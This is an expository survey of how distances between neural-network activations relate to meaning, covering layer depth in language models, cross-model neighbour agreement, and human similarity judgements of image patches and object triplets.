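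Each layer of a language model typically adds its output to its input, so a feature from an early layer keeps contributing to the distance until a later layer cancels it. A deep layer can therefore encode that a text is about a trial and still place it near texts that only end with the same phrase. ResNets also add each block's output to its input, but they change the number of dimensions in their vectors several times and average over all positions at the end. A typical language model keeps the same number of dimensions in every layer.

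The model multiplies the final vector by a set of output weights to get a score for each possible next token. Training therefore encourages two texts to have similar vectors in the last layer if the same word comes next, even if they are about different things. For example, "The Louvre is in" and "The first name of the hotel heiress Hilton is" are both followed by "Paris". Preparing the output can therefore differ from representing what the text is about, whereas in an image classifier the two tasks are nearly the same because the output is the category of what the image shows.

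In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave a well-known early version of the assumption for text. They trained classifiers on the layers of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and concluded that BERT resolves syntax before meaning. For example, parts of speech became readable in earlier layers than information about which expressions refer to the same person. These classifiers are probes like those of Alain and Bengio, so they do not measure distances.

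### Middle layers and the last layer

If abstraction simply increased with depth, the last layer should give the best summary of a text. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this by using the output of every layer in turn to represent whole texts. Their models included three kinds of network:

- Pythia and Llama 3, transformers that predict the next token
- BERT
- Mamba, which also predicts the next token but reads the text through a continually updated state instead of comparing tokens with one another.

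They scored each layer on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a public collection of tests for vectors that represent texts. The tasks were to classify texts, group them, and reorder lists of candidates by relevance.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), an earlier comparison of three models, found a gain of at least 2%.

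Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores slightly overstates that layer's advantage, so the smallest gains may be partly luck. A 16% gain in the average over 32 tasks is too large to explain this way. But that average combines grouping and reordering tasks, which depend on which vectors are close together, with classification tasks, which need not. The result shows that the last layer is often not the best one for representing a text's meaning, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better distances.

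#### The compression explanation

Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers strike a balance: they have discarded low-level noise but have not yet specialised in predicting the next token. To measure how much a layer compresses its input, they take the vectors of all tokens in one text and calculate the fraction $p_i$ of their total squared length that lies along each principal direction $i$. The entropy of these fractions is

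$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If four directions each account for a quarter of the squared length, the entropy is 1.39. If one direction accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Low entropy therefore means that a few directions account for most of the squared length.

In Pythia, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers, and more deeply in larger versions of the model. The dip arose mainly where the network adds a layer's update to the running total. The updates themselves were only mildly compressed, as one would expect if a few dominant directions build up in the total.

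The explanation doesn't cover BERT or Mamba. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout and Mamba's was fairly flat, yet middle layers outperformed the last layer in both. Skean and colleagues also report that entropy and several other measures correlated with the task scores across the layers of one Pythia model. But measures that change gradually with depth tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

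Their comparison with vision transformers gives better evidence that the training task matters. In four of them, accuracy on ImageNet rose until the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its entropy dipped and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers. But AIM is only one model, and the results are less consistent for networks that learn by filling gaps. BERT does best in its middle layers, while BEiT and MAE, which fill in missing image patches, do best in their last layer.

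Research on multiple languages provides another reason to look at the middle layers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an analysis of multilingual models in which the correlation between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declined. This is consistent with the idea that the first and last layers handle the words of a particular language, while the layers between them represent something closer to the content.

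### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies within the set. A thread wound through a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it. Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius around a point. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a thread, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by eight in a solid.

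In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2025), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues report that the intrinsic dimension of activations peaks in the middle layers. They interpret the peak as the phase in which the model first forms an abstract representation of its input. A higher intrinsic dimension means that texts differ in more independent ways, but we can't tell from this measure alone whether those differences are conceptual.

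This rise can coexist with the compression that Skean and colleagues found because the two measures describe different things. Their entropy describes the tokens within one text, while intrinsic dimension describes how many texts are arranged relative to each other. Entropy also gives more weight to directions with large activations, while intrinsic dimension can count a direction along which the points vary only slightly. For example, a cigar-shaped cloud of points has nearly all its variance along one axis but is still three-dimensional.

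A high intrinsic dimension also makes nearest neighbours less distinct. If points are spread evenly in $I$ dimensions, the tenth-nearest neighbour is roughly $10^{1/I}$ times as far away as the nearest, or about 3.2 times as far in two dimensions, 1.26 times in ten and 1.05 times in fifty. Small disturbances could therefore change a text's nearest neighbour most easily in the layers that may hold the most abstract features.

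### Neighbours at different depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared nearest neighbours in 24 models with published weights. The models, all available by the end of 2024, came from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and had 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The inputs were 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, mostly news. For every layer, Wolfram and Schein recorded the activation vector of each text's last token and found its ten nearest neighbours by cosine distance.

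One of the texts was an announcement about training for ice climbing. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, its ten nearest neighbours included an article about reactions to Donald Trump, a Swedish court report and a quiz about a baking programme. Seven of the ten were also neighbours in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company, although the texts seem unrelated. Wolfram and Schein noticed that many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama gave ten different neighbours, six of which also appeared in layer 40 of Gemma. Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature that linked this second group.

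To see whether this was typical, they compared every layer of each model with every layer of the others. They scored each pair of layers by the average fraction of the ten neighbours that the two layers shared. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths, such as 30% of the way through each model, shared more neighbours on average than layers at different depths. Adjacent layers resemble each other, which can make such a pattern look more significant than it is, so Wolfram and Schein shuffled the table of scores in blocks and compared the shuffled versions with the original. The largest p-value was 0.005 with blocks of five by five layers and 0.015 with blocks of ten by ten.

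When models differ in size, their layers correspond unevenly. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs the early layers to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more abstract work that a small model has to compress into fewer layers.

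#### Why there is no single nearest text

In Llama, the text most similar to the climbing announcement at layer 10 is different from the one at layer 30. Gemma largely reproduces both results, so neither is specific to Llama. A claim that two texts are close in a language model is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

The deepest layer may group texts by what comes next, so choosing it doesn't solve this problem. Choosing a middle layer because it scores well on a benchmark is more defensible, but the choice then depends on which similarities the benchmark tests.

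Agreement between models is not evidence of conceptual similarity either. Wolfram and Schein repeated the comparison with meaningless random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Early and late layers of different models still shared many neighbours, mostly because they grouped strings with the same last few characters, such as "Uc". The result also suggests that the last token's vector can depend heavily on how a text ends, which fits the Twitter invitations in the climbing example.

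In a more encouraging test, Wolfram and Schein gave one model passages from English books and another model the same passages in German. The models still partly agreed on which passages were neighbours, though much less than within one language. Their middle layers also resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers. Since spelling differs between the languages, at least part of the shared structure must come from something else, such as topic, names or sentence length.

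Even in a fixed layer, how far two models agree also depends on the texts a researcher chooses. On web text, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version shared neighbours at all depths, but on prompts that contained instructions, they shared far fewer in the late layers.

The agreement between models is some evidence of the stability across training runs that Yao and colleagues asked for, but only for the order of neighbours, not their distances. Wolfram and Schein used cosine distance, so the neighbours by Euclidean distance could differ where the vectors vary in length.

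### How much agreement is chance?

Two unrelated layers can look similar for statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. The hypothesis is that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text.

A layer's width can inflate scores on measures that compare the whole arrangement of points, such as centred kernel alignment. If a layer has far more neurons than there are inputs, random activation vectors are all almost equally far apart. Any two random arrangements then look alike, so the score approaches its maximum of 1.

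The number of layers can inflate a score too. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. With more pairs to choose from, the best match improves even if nothing is related. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and a spread of at most $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most about

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$$

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the inputs of one model, so that a picture no longer goes with its own caption, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. After at least 200 shuffles, they find a threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. An observed score $s$ then becomes

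$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images with their texts. It lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the fraction of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the same correction.

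#### Does this affect the 24 models?

The number of neurons in a layer does not affect the chance level of the score that Wolfram and Schein used. If two layers are unrelated, each of a text's ten nearest neighbours in one layer has a 10 in 2,047 chance of also being among its ten nearest neighbours in the other, so the expected overlap is 0.49%.

Searching over layers also matters little. Wolfram and Schein's main test compares averages over groups of layer pairs and doesn't pick out the best pair. Even if it did, the effect would be tiny. Their formula for chance scores gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 percentage points, and the two deepest models have 80 layers each, or 6,400 pairs, so the bound above puts the expected best chance score at about 0.7%. By comparison, the two layers in the climbing example shared 70% of their neighbours for that text, and Wolfram and Schein consider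 scores of 40% when discussing what chance could produce.

Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models and with other vision models, so their experiments do not directly confirm the result for pairs of language models. Their correction also removes only chance agreement, so it would not remove agreement that comes from grouping random strings by their last characters, which is a real regularity but not a conceptual one.

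After correction, their results showed that models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. The evidence about distances comes mainly from a version of centred kernel alignment that is sensitive to short distances, which detected no agreement above chance. A less noisy measure might detect some. Until one does, evidence that models share neighbours does not justify treating two inputs 5 apart as half as similar as two inputs 2.5 apart.

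### When semantic structure appears during training

The distances in a layer also change during training. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines why language models represent which passages resemble each other, when the theory of neural collapse would seem to predict that they don't. Neural collapse makes all classes in a classifier equally distant, whatever they mean. The theory appears to apply to language models because long passages almost never occur twice, so nearly every passage in the training data has exactly one next token, like an image with one label.

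They trained small transformers on three invented languages in which they knew every relevant similarity. Each input had one correct next token.

| Language | Input | What determines the next token | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| colours and shapes | an identity number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety such as "small circle" | colour and shape together, with 2 × 4 possible answers | 800 |
| template sentences | an identity number, then a subject, a verb and other words in a fixed order | the class of the subject and the class of the verb, with 10 × 10 combinations | 10,000 |
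| nested phrases | words with brackets that mark a tree structure | the class of one earlier word, which depends on the tree | 2,000 |

Zhao and colleagues compared the last layer with two reference geometries. In the semantic geometry, the similarity of two inputs is the number of hidden attributes they share. In the label-only geometry, inputs with the same next token are alike, and all pairs with different next tokens are equally dissimilar. The researchers calculated the inner product of every pair of activation vectors and correlated these values with each reference.

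In the semantic geometry for the language of colours and shapes, the squared distance is proportional to the number of attributes that differ. A red circle is therefore 1.41 times as far from a blue star as from a red square. In the label-only geometry, the red circle is equally far from both.

After 30 passes through the data, the activations for colours and shapes already clearly followed the semantic geometry, and in some models the correlation came close to 1. By 10,000 passes it had weakened, and the activations had moved towards the label-only geometry. Wider models showed both phases more strongly, so limited capacity does not explain the early structure. The pattern also appeared when Zhao and colleagues left out all pairs with the same next token, so the early correlation did not come only from inputs with identical answers.

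The other two languages followed the same course, but less completely. In the template sentences, where some classes were much more common than others, some structure between labels remained at the end. In the nested phrases, the semantic structure peaked later and was still faintly visible after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow models.

The label-only geometry was generally strongest near the output, which fits the idea that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token. For colours and shapes, semantic structure could persist in earlier and middle layers after it had faded from the last layer. But in the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both kinds of structure at once, so the results don't support a simple rule that semantic structure appears in middle layers but not late ones.

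A simplified model without attention or multiple layers shows why the semantic phase comes first. If the final classifier's weights $W$ are fixed and equally spaced, the first training step changes the vectors of the different labels approximately in proportion to

$$W\,(I+m\,B^\top B)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents each label's own contribution, $m$ is the number of inputs per label, and $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that two labels share. With 100 inputs per label, the shared attributes dominate. Inputs with a common attribute use some of the same weights, so a step that improves the prediction for one also changes the predictions for the others. The early structure therefore comes from overlap between inputs. In this model, the inputs overlap from the start because they list attributes such as "red" directly, whereas the transformers received only shades such as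 "dark red" and had to learn which shades belong together.

The simplified model reaches the label-only geometry because it rescales every vector to length 1. Without that step, it keeps its semantic structure even at the end of training.

It is unclear which phase a full-sized language model would be in. The toy models were trained on the same few hundred or thousand inputs 10,000 times, while developers usually train language models on far more text with little repetition. Real text also contains short contexts that recur with different next words, which gives the model another source of information about similarity. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether semantic structure would fade at all under those conditions.

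## Human judgements of distorted image patches

Researchers can test whether nearby activations mean similar inputs by asking people which images look alike. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) did this on a large scale in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, which is often cited in papers that rely on distances between activations. They found that distances between network activations predict surprisingly well which of two distorted copies people will judge closer to an original image. This finding is narrower than the claim that images with nearby activations share concepts.

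The practical motive was to evaluate software that sharpens, compresses or colours images. Comparing the output with the original pixel by pixel works badly. For example, blurring a photograph changes its pixels only a little, but people notice it at once. Many engineers were already using distances between the activations of VGG, an image classifier, without knowing how well those distances matched human perception.

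### The question and the patches

Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. People recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks gave 484,000 answers in all, taking about three seconds for each. Two people judged each item meant for training a metric, and five judged each item meant for testing one.

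The altered versions came from three sources:

- simple edits, such as noise, blur, small shifts and compression, either singly or two in a row
- 96 neural networks that Zhang and colleagues trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise, to reproduce the typical flaws of such networks
- existing programs that enlarge images, sharpen video, insert new frames into video or colour grey photographs.

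One test set came from the edits, one from the 96 networks, and one from each of the four kinds of program. The whole collection is called BAPPS.

Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly because full images vary too much to sample well, and partly because networks that generate images often learn from patches. They also wanted to limit the influence of meaning. They note that a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, and people can choose which to judge by. A small patch often shows only part of an object, which leaves less room for judging by what the image depicts.

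People in the main test could choose what to attend to, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with a correct answer. They showed an original and an altered patch for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Metrics that matched people's judgements in the main test also tended to predict which pairs people would confuse (a correlation of 0.93 across metrics). The judgements therefore seem to reflect how visible the distortion is, not just preference.

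### From activations to a distance

The distance combines activations from several layers of a convolutional network, five in the case of AlexNet and VGG. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run both patches through the network and record the activations of the chosen layers.
2. At each position in a layer, divide the list of channel activations by its length, so that the new list has length 1.
3. Subtract one patch's list from the other's at the same position, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
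4. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
5. Average these sums over all positions in the layer, then add the averages of all the layers.

Let $\hat y^{\,\ell}_p$ be the normalised list at position $p$ of layer $\ell$ for patch $x$, and $\hat y^{\,\ell}_{0,p}$ the one for patch $x_0$. With $N_\ell$ positions in the layer and a weight for each channel in $w_\ell$, the distance is

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\sum_{p}\big\lVert w_\ell\odot(\hat y^{\,\ell}_p-\hat y^{\,\ell}_{0,p})\big\rVert^2$$

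where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (3, 4) at some position for one patch and (4, 3) for the other. Normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). If both weights are 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

In the basic version, every weight is 1 and each position contributes twice its cosine distance. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions on the human answers and called them Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). The simplest of these leaves the network unchanged and learns only the channel weights, 1,472 of them for VGG. The weights can't be negative, because a larger difference in a channel should never reduce the distance between two patches.

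### Results on the six test sets

A metric's score on each item is the share of people who chose the version to which it assigns the smaller distance. If four out of five people chose the left version and the metric gives that version the smaller distance, it scores 80%. Random guessing scores 50% on average. SSIM, shown in the table, is a widely used formula that compares the local structure of two images without a neural network.

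| Agreement with people (%) | Edits and 96 networks | Four kinds of program | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| pixel distance | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| untrained network | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| BiGAN, trained without labels | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 78.0 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| AlexNet | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| VGG | 75.7 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
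| AlexNet with learned channel weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| AlexNet, all weights retrained on the answers | 80.6 | 64.3 | 69.7 |

The three ImageNet classifiers scored well above pixel distance and SSIM, although nobody had trained them to judge distortion. An untrained network scored only about one point higher than pixel distance, so the layered architecture alone does not explain the result. Labels aren't necessary, since BiGAN, which learned by generating images without them, did about as well as the classifiers.

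A metric can score higher than people do on this test. If a fraction $p$ of people chose one version, Zhang and colleagues give a person an expected score of $p^2+(1-p)^2$. With four votes out of five this is 68%, but a metric that matched the majority would score 80%. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, ran a simulation with the real votes and put the maximum score at about 80%.

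The formula also lets a person agree with their own answer, because it draws both answers from the same small group. If $A$ is the score it gives for $n$ people, two different people agree with probability

$$\frac{nA-1}{n-1}$$

With $A=0.739$ and $n=5$, this is 67.4%. A person chosen at random would thus agree with AlexNet slightly more often than with another person, so the gap between 68.9% and 73.9% is not evidence that AlexNet falls short of a typical person. AlexNet's slight advantage is not very surprising, because individual answers are noisy and a metric gives the same answer every time.

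#### What training on the answers changed

Learning the channel weights helped on 11 of the 12 combinations of three networks and four kinds of program, even though the training data contained no output from these programs. Retraining all of a network's weights helped more on the kinds of damage it had trained on, but on the programs' output all three networks scored lower than they did with learned channel weights, though VGG by only 0.1 points. AlexNet also fell below its original score, while SqueezeNet and VGG stayed above theirs.

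Zhang and colleagues conclude that training directly for a low-level task can work less well than reusing features from a high-level one. The differences are around a point, so the finding is best seen as a warning about overfitting to particular kinds of distortion.

The learned weights also show which layers were useful. In AlexNet, 80% of the weights in the first layer fell to zero, which left about 13 of its 64 channels in use. In the fifth layer, only 28% fell to zero, which left about 185 of 256. Channels in later layers therefore help predict how people judge even blur and noise. But the number of channels in use doesn't measure how much each layer contributes to the distance, because the remaining weights differ in size.

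### What people did not judge

Zhang and colleagues write that in representations that work well for semantic tasks, "Euclidean distance is highly predictive of perceptual similarity judgments". Papers on methods that group image segments into concepts have cited the study to support a broader claim, that distance in a late layer tracks shared concepts. The experiment could not test this claim because both versions in every item came from the same original patch. Participants never had to judge which kinds of object are more alike, so a metric could score perfectly without representing objects.

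The distance also differed from the one Krizhevsky and colleagues used in 2012, which was raw Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer alone. The patch distance adds up distances from several layers, so its success could come largely from the early and middle ones. It also leaves out the length of the activation vector at each position, which affects raw Euclidean distance.

The patch distance also depends on alignment. It compares each position in one image with the same position in the other, which makes sense when both are copies of the same original. But two photographs of a dog could be far apart if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The test also only checks which of two distances from the same original is smaller, so it provides no evidence that distances from different originals are comparable.

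### Better classifiers can agree less with people

One result suggested a link between judging patches and recognising objects. Among networks with AlexNet's design trained on different tasks, those with better features for classification tended to agree more with people about patches (a correlation of 0.64). Zhang and colleagues concluded that "a good feature is a good feature". If this held in general, networks that recognised objects better would also give distances that matched human judgements more closely.

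Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and scored them on the same patches with the unweighted distance. They found that agreement with people rose with accuracy among weak classifiers but fell with accuracy among moderate and strong ones, where the correlation was −0.84 across the standard designs. ResNet-18 classified 52.0% of pictures correctly and scored 68.5% on the patches, while EfficientNet-B5, a more modern design, classified 66.3% correctly and scored 67.2%. ResNet-6, which has only six layers, scored higher than both on the patches, at 69.1%.

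Stopping the training early had a similar effect. The table gives the agreement of five networks after full training and at the best point during training. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Agreement with people (%) | Full training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

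The large ResNets peaked within the first few passes through the data, when they classified only 15% to 25% of pictures correctly. These differences are small, and choosing the best point after seeing the scores exaggerates them a little. But the same rise and fall appeared when Kumar and colleagues varied the width, the depth or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Even the worst of the fully trained networks scored well above pixel distance.

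Agreement may fall because a good classifier learns to ignore distortion, since a blurred dog is still a dog. Neural collapse would be the extreme case. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring how much farther, on average, the version that people rejected was from the original than the version they chose. In ResNet-200, this margin stayed fairly constant during training while agreement fell. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the average margin can stay the same while more individual pairs are in the wrong order.

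Kumar and colleagues also checked whether strong classifiers have a particular layer where distances match human judgements better. In ResNets of every depth, the third of four stages gave the best agreement, but even at that stage deeper networks agreed less well. Training on fewer classes narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 without closing it, and none of the other explanations they tested accounted for the decline.

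The training task seems to matter too. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design to classify images and to model what images look like in general, varying only the balance between the two tasks. Agreement with people on the patches was highest for a mixture rather than for either task alone. This fits the idea that classification alone discards some of the detail people notice, while modelling images alone does too little to make the network organise that detail.

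Newer methods have not clearly outperformed older ones on these patches. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.688, higher than every metric it compares but close to AlexNet's 2018 score. It also notes that five answers per item leave considerable uncertainty about what people in general would choose. Given that uncertainty, a one-point difference between two metrics is little evidence of which one is closer to human perception.

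### From patches to whole images

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) came closer to the way researchers usually compare activations by using whole images and, for most networks, a single vector from the end of the network. They generated triplets of images with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, and used the same prompt for all three, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. The images in a triplet therefore showed the same kind of thing but differed in pose, viewpoint, colour, layout or number of objects. People chose which of two images was more similar to the third.

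Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 triplets and repeatedly dropped those on which people disagreed. This removed about 80% of the triplets, including the ones people found hard. The remaining 20,019 triplets, called NIGHTS, each have at least six unanimous votes. A metric could in principle agree with every answer, so scores on NIGHTS are not comparable with scores on the distorted patches.

| Metric | Agreement on NIGHTS (%) |
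|---|---|
| pixel distance | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS, with AlexNet | 70.7 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 83.1 |
| DISTS, built on VGG | 86.0 |
| DINO, trained on images without labels | 90.1 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 90.8 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 |

For CLIP and DINO, the metric is the cosine distance between the networks' final vectors. DINO's score of 90.1% is good evidence that cosine distance in one late layer can match human judgements of whole images without any training on those judgements, but it doesn't show that raw Euclidean distance can do the same.

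LPIPS did much worse here than DISTS, although both use convolutional networks of a similar age. DISTS includes a summary of texture across the whole image, while LPIPS compares images position by position, so LPIPS may have done worse partly because it is more sensitive to misalignment. Averaging over positions also helped on the patches, where Kumar and colleagues improved ResNet-6 from 69.1% to 69.7% by averaging each channel over all positions before comparing.

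DreamSim joins the vectors of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and adjusts a small fraction of the networks' weights to fit the answers in NIGHTS. Its results depend considerably on colour. Simply comparing foreground colours gave the same choice as DreamSim in 71.7% of triplets. Every triplet shows one kind of thing, so people had little besides appearance to judge by.

### Similar in what respect?

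A single distance fixes how much each difference between two images counts. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2018 study, instead asked people to judge one aspect at a time, such as lighting, pose or background. People saw three images and picked the odd one out for that aspect. The study collected about a million answers, with around ten aspects for each set of three images, and the odd one out often changed with the aspect.

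LPIPS agreed with people 46.2% of the time and DreamSim 50.5%, where guessing would give 33.3%. Both metrics can only give the same answer for every aspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google that received the aspect as text, reached 58.4%, and a model that Wang and colleagues trained on the new answers came within 2.8 points of the human score of 67.5%. The human score is biased upward in the same way as the one for the patches. With nearly five votes per question, two different people would agree about 59% of the time, so Gemini agreed with people about as often as they would agree with each other.

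After Wang and colleagues trained both methods on their data, adding up differences in several layers, as LPIPS does, was not clearly better than comparing final vectors. Even the trained model could not fully separate one aspect from the rest. When they asked it to compare only the number of objects, it still rated two ducks as more similar to another two ducks than to two objects of another kind.

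Making a metric agree better with people about how images look can also make it agree less about what they depict. When Fu and colleagues adjusted networks to fit NIGHTS, agreement with human judgements of the BAPPS patches improved in nearly all of them, but agreement with human judgements about kinds of objects declined. They suggest that people who judge quickly go by appearance more than by category. However, the design of NIGHTS is enough to explain the decline, because the three images in each comparison share a category, so recognising it doesn't help a metric match people's choices.

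*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) therefore measures how well six recent vision models agree with people on fine visual similarity and, separately, on coarse, semantic similarity. Agreement was generally lower for semantic similarity, and models with higher semantic agreement also tended to have features that people found easier to interpret. That relationship is tentative because it rests on only six models, but it suggests that a high score on NIGHTS or BAPPS is a poor guide to whether a model's distances reflect concepts.

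## Human judgements of how alike concepts are

Some experiments have asked people to compare different kinds of object, or the meanings of words. These come much closer than the comparisons of distorted patches to testing whether distance between activations tracks shared concepts. The distances agree moderately with people's answers at first, but agreement often improves a lot when researchers stretch the activation space to fit those answers.

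### The odd-one-out task

*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes the THINGS collection, which contains 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three different kinds of object and picks the one least like the other two. A candelabra is the obvious choice when it appears with a cat and a dog, but people disagree when it appears with a knife and a table.

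Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared dozens of image networks with 1.46 million such answers, which Hebart and colleagues had collected from 5,301 people. They read a network's answer from its activations in three steps:

1. Run the three photographs through the network and record an activation vector for each, usually from the penultimate layer or the output.
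2. Calculate the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs.
3. Take the most similar pair as belonging together, which makes the remaining photograph the odd one out.

The score is the percentage of human answers that the network matches. Guessing gives 33.3%, and no network can reach 100% because people disagree. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated that the highest possible score is 67.2%. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing and that maximum.

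These scores are for cosine similarity, so they could differ for Euclidean distance.

### Scale, architecture and training

Scores ranged from about 37% to about 54%. The table shows seven of the networks and their scores after the transformation described below. SwAV and SimCLR learn from unlabeled images.

| Network | Training data | Untransformed (%) | Transformed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with labels | 38.3 | 50.5 |
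| SwAV | ImageNet without labels | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | images with captions | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet with labels | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet with labels | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | about 3 billion labelled images | 53.9 | 61.2 |

ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of 0.10) and the number of weights hardly predicted these scores. On the distorted patches, however, strong classifiers agreed less with people as they became more accurate.

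Muttenthaler and colleagues separated the effects of architecture and training by comparing networks that differed in only one of the two. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, which had the same training objective, scored 50.4% and 51.7%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 73.6% and 80.8%. Scores varied more among copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives. For example, an objective that discourages overconfident answers gave 45.8%, and one that compares only the directions of vectors gave 52.8%. Among networks that learn without labels, SimCLR scored higher than SwAV, probably because its objective pushes different images apart as well as pulling altered copies of the same image together.

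They conclude that the objective and the training data matter, while architecture and size have essentially no effect. The evidence about architecture is good only within convolutional networks. The vision transformers trained on ImageNet scored much lower than most convolutional networks, but they also came from other sources and had different training settings, so we can't tell which difference lowered their scores.

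Later layers generally matched people better than earlier ones. In classifiers with the usual training objective, the output scores for the labels matched people better than the penultimate layer did. But the best layer depends on the network and the task. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that the best match with people came from the last layer in convolutional networks, but from middle layers in vision transformers trained on images with captions.

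### What a linear transformation recovers

Muttenthaler and colleagues then asked how well the networks would do if the features in each layer had different weights. They learned a matrix $W$ for each network and replaced every activation vector $x$ with $Wx$. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ became

$$S_{ij}=(Wx_i)\cdot(Wx_j)$$

and the probability that a person would pair $a$ and $b$ in a triplet $i,j,k$ was

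$$p(a,b)=\frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The researchers chose the $W$ that made the human answers most probable, with a penalty on large entries. They tested it only on triplets in which none of the objects had been used for fitting.

The transformation raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score from 46.7% to 60.6%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the ceiling. It also improved agreement on two other collections, in which people had placed photographs of similar objects close together on a screen, so the matrix had learned more than the answers to one task.

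We can write the same change as a new distance:

$$D_W(x_i,x_j)^2=(x_i-x_j)^\top W^\top W\,(x_i-x_j)$$

This has the form of the Mahalanobis distance, with $W^\top W$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$, but the weights come from human answers instead of from how much the data vary. The layer from the introduction encodes "dog" with scale 2 and "outdoors" with scale 3, in perpendicular directions. If $W$ doubles the "dog" direction, its scale becomes 4. A dog outdoors is then at distance 3 from a dog indoors and 4 from a cat outdoors, so its nearest neighbour is now the dog indoors.

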